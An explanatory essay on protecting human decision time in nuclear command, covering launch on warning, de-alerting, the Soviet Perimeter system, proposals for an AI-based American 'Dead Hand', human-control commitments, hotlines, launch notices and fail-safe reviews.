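An enemy can exploit speed too. Decoys can make an automatic defence waste its interceptors, and a false track can make it fire at its own side. An enemy might also blind one sensor to prevent confirmation and prolong a hold. Commanders could respond by raising their alert level when a sensor fails, without treating the failure as proof of an attack.

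Some armed forces may still refuse to wait. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missing real threats, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. Richter and Tom also report praise for a Chinese missile-force research official who removed security measures that slowed command procedures. But Chinese opinion is not uniform. In 2021, an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation.

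A delay that exists only as an instruction is easy to drop, as Schelling saw. Engineers could build the delay into the launch equipment so that removing it took days. Leaders could not then shorten it if the threat changed, and an opponent still could not check that it was there.

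## Doctrine and agreements that protect decision time

Engineers can build a delay into launch equipment, but governments decide whether their nuclear forces need to launch quickly. Governments can also agree with rivals to explain a missile test or an accident before anyone responds to it. Most nuclear-armed governments now promise that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, but these promises do not guarantee a minimum time to decide.

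### Keeping or dropping launch on warning

Ford (2010) argues in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* that officials and their critics are both partly right about whether the United States has a launch-on-warning policy. Late in the Cold War, crews could reportedly launch about 90 percent of the Minuteman missiles within three minutes of receiving a valid order. But neither superpower committed itself to launching on warning, and both spent heavily on forces that could survive an attack.

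Keeping the option to launch on warning means an attacker can never be sure of destroying missiles in their silos, but a leader might also use it on a false alarm. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn doubted that relying on launch on warning would deter an attack. An enemy might find a way to fool the sensors, or might not believe that a President would start a nuclear war on evidence that could be wrong.

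Bruce Blair argued that leaders would feel strong pressure to launch early whatever their official policy. He worried more about the command system than about the missiles. A large attack could kill the President, destroy command posts and cut communications, so nobody could organise the retaliation the war plans required. Submarines do not remove this pressure if nobody can send them an order.

If Blair is right, renouncing launch on warning would achieve little by itself. Ford therefore recommends strengthening command and communications so that a President could credibly ride out an attack. Leaders would then have less reason to hurry, even though missiles could still be launched as quickly as before.

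Ford also recommends ballistic missile defences, which are harder to justify on these grounds. They could protect a country under attack, but they could also help an aggressor stop the few missiles its rival had left after a first strike. The aggressor would then expect to lose less by striking first, so the rival might feel less safe.

A government that gives up launch under attack accepts that a real attack could destroy its silo missiles. The United States could retaliate without those missiles more easily than a country with few submarines. In 2013, President Barack Obama's administration told planners to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, but kept the ability to do it.

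### Lowering alert and the race to restore it

De-alerting means physically changing weapons so that they need hours, days or longer to launch, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. Britain has done a version of this since 1998. The missiles on its patrolling submarine are normally at several days' notice to fire, and the submarine relies on staying hidden.

Other precedents are weaker. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union took thousands of warheads off alert, but Ford points out that they mostly chose weapons they no longer needed. In 1994, the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Crews could restore the targets within minutes, so the agreement gave leaders almost no extra time to check a warning.

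Results from Barrett and colleagues' model suggest that lower alert reduces the risk of a launch on a false alarm, but they largely follow from the model's assumptions. The main objection to lowering alert is that both sides might race to restore it in a crisis. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to put warheads back on their missiles, and one starts six hours before the other. It then has six hours in which it could destroy the other's weapons before they are ready. If it expects a loss of 100 from being struck first and 20 from striking first during those hours, its threshold for attacking falls to a 0.2 chance of being attacked. Each side would also see the other preparing, which would raise its estimate of that chance.

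Survivable forces make the race much less dangerous. If the slower country has enough submarines at sea, it can still retaliate two days later. The faster country's expected loss from striking first might then stay at 80 and its threshold at 0.8, so it would gain little by finishing first.

This reply works well for Britain but less well for a country that has few submarines or whose mobile launchers an enemy might find. It also depends on crews being able to receive orders after an attack, which was Blair's main concern. Putting forces back on alert would still send an alarming political signal, even if it gave neither side a military advantage.

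Podvig has argued that governments could lower the alert level of their missiles without letting rivals verify it. A rival unsure which missiles were ready to launch could not plan to take advantage of those that weren't, and would have less to react to when missiles returned to alert. The government would be less likely to launch on a false alarm, but the rival could not be sure of that and might remain just as nervous.

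### Deciding early, launching later

A leader who fears being killed or cut off in an attack could order retaliation before the missiles land but delay the launch. Suppose a warning predicts that missiles will land in 25 minutes. At minute 20, the President orders submarines to fire at minute 60, but only if command posts confirm nuclear explosions on American territory. If the alarm is false, nothing explodes and the order lapses.

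The condition attached to a delayed launch order matters more than the delay. If crews must fire unless the President cancels the order, a communications failure could start a war. If the cancellation had a one in 100 chance of not arriving, about one in every 100 false alarms handled this way would end in a launch. Requiring confirmation avoids this danger, but an attack that destroys communications might then prevent retaliation. Neither version can save missiles in silos, so a delayed launch suits submarines and bombers best.

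Delegating authority in advance also protects against the loss of a country's leaders. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

Delegating launch authority protects decision time only if officers must wait for strong evidence of an attack. A British submarine commander must establish that the government no longer exists before opening the letter of last resort, and has no silo-based missiles that could be lost by waiting. An officer with authority to fire on a warning may have only minutes to decide.

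### The Soviet answer: Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", combined automated sensors with advance authority to launch. The Soviet military tested it in 1984 and put it into service in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from Blair, David Hoffman and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems.

By their accounts, once the leadership had activated the system, sensors monitored Soviet territory for the light, radiation and shock waves of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected explosions and the links to the General Staff had failed, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire.

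The officers' role is disputed. Popular accounts often describe a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself, and a few former Soviet officials spoke of a fully automatic design. Hoffman says Soviet leaders rejected that version. Even if the system had a crew, it is unclear how free the officers were to refuse. Cut off from their commanders, they would have had few ways to check the sensor data. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders do not know how Russia has changed it.

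Yarynich described Perimeter as a way to restrain leaders who might otherwise launch too soon on a doubtful warning. Leaders could activate it and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the system would do nothing.

The historical evidence for that effect is weak. According to Ford, the Soviet Union finished deploying its early-warning satellites by 1987 and had practiced launching large nuclear forces on warning by 1988. Perimeter was already in service by then, so having it did not lead Soviet planners to give up launching on warning. Perimeter could not protect missiles in their silos, so planners still had a reason to launch early. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American attack on the Soviet leadership as a publicly known system might have.

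### Lowther and McGiffin's American version

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* on War on the Rocks. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, were leaving the US president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct American forces according to responses chosen in advance.

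The problem is partly real. A sudden attack on Washington could kill the President before he gave an order, and better communications might not prevent this. A credible system for retaliating even if the President were killed could make such an attack less attractive.

Their proposal met strong opposition. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, supported wide military use of AI but said that nuclear command was the exception. Luke O'Brien argued against the proposal on the same website in *Whither Skynet?* (2019).

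Faster missiles do not make submarines at sea easier to find, so the United States could still retaliate without responding in minutes. An automated system would also have to recognise a nuclear attack without any real examples to learn from. Responses chosen in advance could not take account of unexpected facts, whereas Air Marshal Slemon did so in 1960 when he learned that Khrushchev was in New York.

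The system's risk depends largely on when it would act. If it launched on sensor warnings, it would remove the checks that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If it waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, it would avoid most false alarms and would not need to be especially fast. Lowther and McGiffin's argument that warning times are shrinking therefore supports the more dangerous version, though the safer one could address their concern about the death of the President. They renewed their proposal in 2024.

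### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rules for conventional weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It exempts weapons from senior review when they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical attacks. A person must supervise these weapons, and they must fire at equipment, such as incoming missiles, rather than at people. The 2023 version added another exemption for weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

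Automatic fire is easier to justify when a ship's crew would otherwise die than when only a drone is at risk. A flash war is also most plausible when two uncrewed forces are near each other. The rules still require supervision, but they do not specify how many seconds the supervisor must have to intervene.

These rules may soon change because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. It also told national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping systems controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action "as needed". It sets no minimum time for people to do this.

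The President signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, which made the update due by 3 September. No new text appears to be public. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The difference affects decision time because only a semi-autonomous weapon keeps a human in the loop.

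### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

American law and policy are stricter for nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a President's nuclear decisions. A system that launched without such an action would conflict with this policy. In May 2026, the Trump administration renewed the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop.

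Other governments have made narrower or vaguer promises. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a political commitment that neither side could verify. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by seven nuclear-armed states, but none by Israel or North Korea.

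In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also warns of "shortened action and response windows" but does not propose a minimum decision time.

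No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. Some opposed it in committee and are listed in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The others abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

| State | What it has said people will control | UN resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Informing and executing the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Against |
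| Russia | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgement playing a decisive role | Against |
| Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Against |
| China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle it says it supports | Abstained |

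The nuclear states seem more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons than to let other countries define it, so their votes are poor evidence that they want machines to launch these weapons. Britain and France opposed a resolution that quoted their own policy with approval. The United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 to 5. Its delegation objected that this resolution could lead to centralised global control of the technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

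### Other international commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 as a voluntary set of principles. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Endorsing states agree to train users against automation bias and to retain the ability to disengage systems that behave unexpectedly. The first version included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that commitment when it revised the declaration in November 2023.

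Two major conferences in 2026 produced no binding rules. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The treaty's members therefore did not agree on a common standard for AI in nuclear command.

In November, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. In the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 163 countries supported a resolution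 on such weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), but Assembly resolutions do not bind the states that make the weapons.

### Why a human decision can still be too fast

Suppose a leader has eight minutes to decide whether to launch, and radar will confirm or contradict the warning after five. A leader who orders a launch after 20 seconds, without waiting for the radar, still satisfies a requirement for a human decision. So does an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it.

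A human decision can also come long before the event. A President who approved the automatic responses Lowther and McGiffin proposed would be deciding perhaps years before an attack, without any evidence about it. Perimeter's crew would have decided after the explosions, but their orders may have left them little choice. Rules on human control therefore need to specify when the person decides and what evidence that person must have.

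Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, adds in its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that speed may weaken oversight of the plans as well as the decisions. If software helps write the attack options in advance, a President with several minutes to choose among them may have no time to ask why a less destructive option is missing.

A universal minimum decision time of, say, 10 minutes would be too long for a ship under attack and too short for some nuclear warnings. A government could instead promise not to launch nuclear weapons until a second, independent sensor had confirmed an attack. It could also forbid commanders to shorten the President's conference because software had produced its assessment sooner. Rivals could not easily verify either rule, but officers could follow and practise both.

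Even the existing terms are unsettled. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared "meaningful control", "human judgement" and "human control" in China, India and the United States, relying partly on media and technical reports because official policy is unclear (SIPRI 2026). Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. The Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the general principle into practice.

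### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Washington and Moscow took about half a day to arrive and be translated. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link in 1963 and first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israel attacked the American ship USS *Liberty* by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why American aircraft were flying towards the area, so Kosygin did not have to guess whether they were joining the war.

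The hotline was useful there because the aircraft were real and radar could not show their purpose. A hotline is less useful when missiles may be minutes away. Finding leaders takes time, messages may need translation, and a country launching a surprise attack would deny it. In 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. There is no public record of either government doing so during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983. Staff had rejected most of those alarms within about six minutes.

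A hotline also helps only if both sides use it. India did not use its hotline with Pakistan after accidentally launching a missile in 2022, but the two countries' generals used it to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse to talk in order to show anger, which closes the channel when it is most useful.

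### Notice of missile launches

Advance notice can shorten resolution time by letting officers match a missile on their screens to an announced launch. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missiles. After Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, it said it would keep to the 1988 agreement. New START expired in 2026.

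Russia notified the United States of a wartime missile launch on 21 November 2024, when it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russian officials said they gave the warning about 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received brief advance notice. The missile could have carried nuclear warheads, so the warning gave American officers a reason not to treat the launch as the start of a nuclear attack. They still needed their own sensors to check the warning, because a government planning a surprise attack could send a false one.

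Launch notices fail if they do not reach radar operators, as happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data, but they never opened it. India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement, which does not cover cruise missiles such as the one India accidentally launched in 2022.

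### Agreements on autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They modeled it on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together. Those rules include a ban on simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss incidents.

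An agreement on autonomous craft could require them to keep a minimum distance from foreign vessels and to signal that no one is on board. Governments might also agree that an uncrewed craft would not return fire without a person's approval. Rivals could observe distances and signals without seeing each other's software, but they would learn that a craft could return fire without approval only after it had done so. An opponent could also use the published rules to harass a drone or block its path. No rival powers have adopted such an agreement, so it has not been tested in a crisis.

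On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced plans for regular talks with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help if one government needed to explain that its software had acted by mistake, especially if technical staff could use it without waiting for political leaders to approve a call. It is not publicly known to have been used in a crisis.

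### Fail-safe reviews

A government can look for weaknesses in its own systems without a rival's cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends periodic fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts examine how accident, misunderstanding or unauthorised action could lead to nuclear use. After an American review in the early 1990s, the Navy fitted its missile submarines with locks that need a code from outside the vessel. In December 2021, Congress required another review.

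The Initiative argues that AI makes older reviews less reliable, because reviewers assumed that engineers could test systems adequately and that the systems would behave largely as designed. It wants reviewers to examine AI in the command system itself and in intelligence, targeting and other work that could influence a nuclear decision.

A review could also measure decision time directly. Reviewers could introduce false warnings into exercises on a separate training system, record how long staff took to recognize them as false, and compare that time with how soon the person playing the President gave an order. If the order often came first, the reviewers could recommend a longer minimum wait, a faster second sensor or fewer steps before the conference. Officials could make those changes before a crisis, without revealing the results to a rival.
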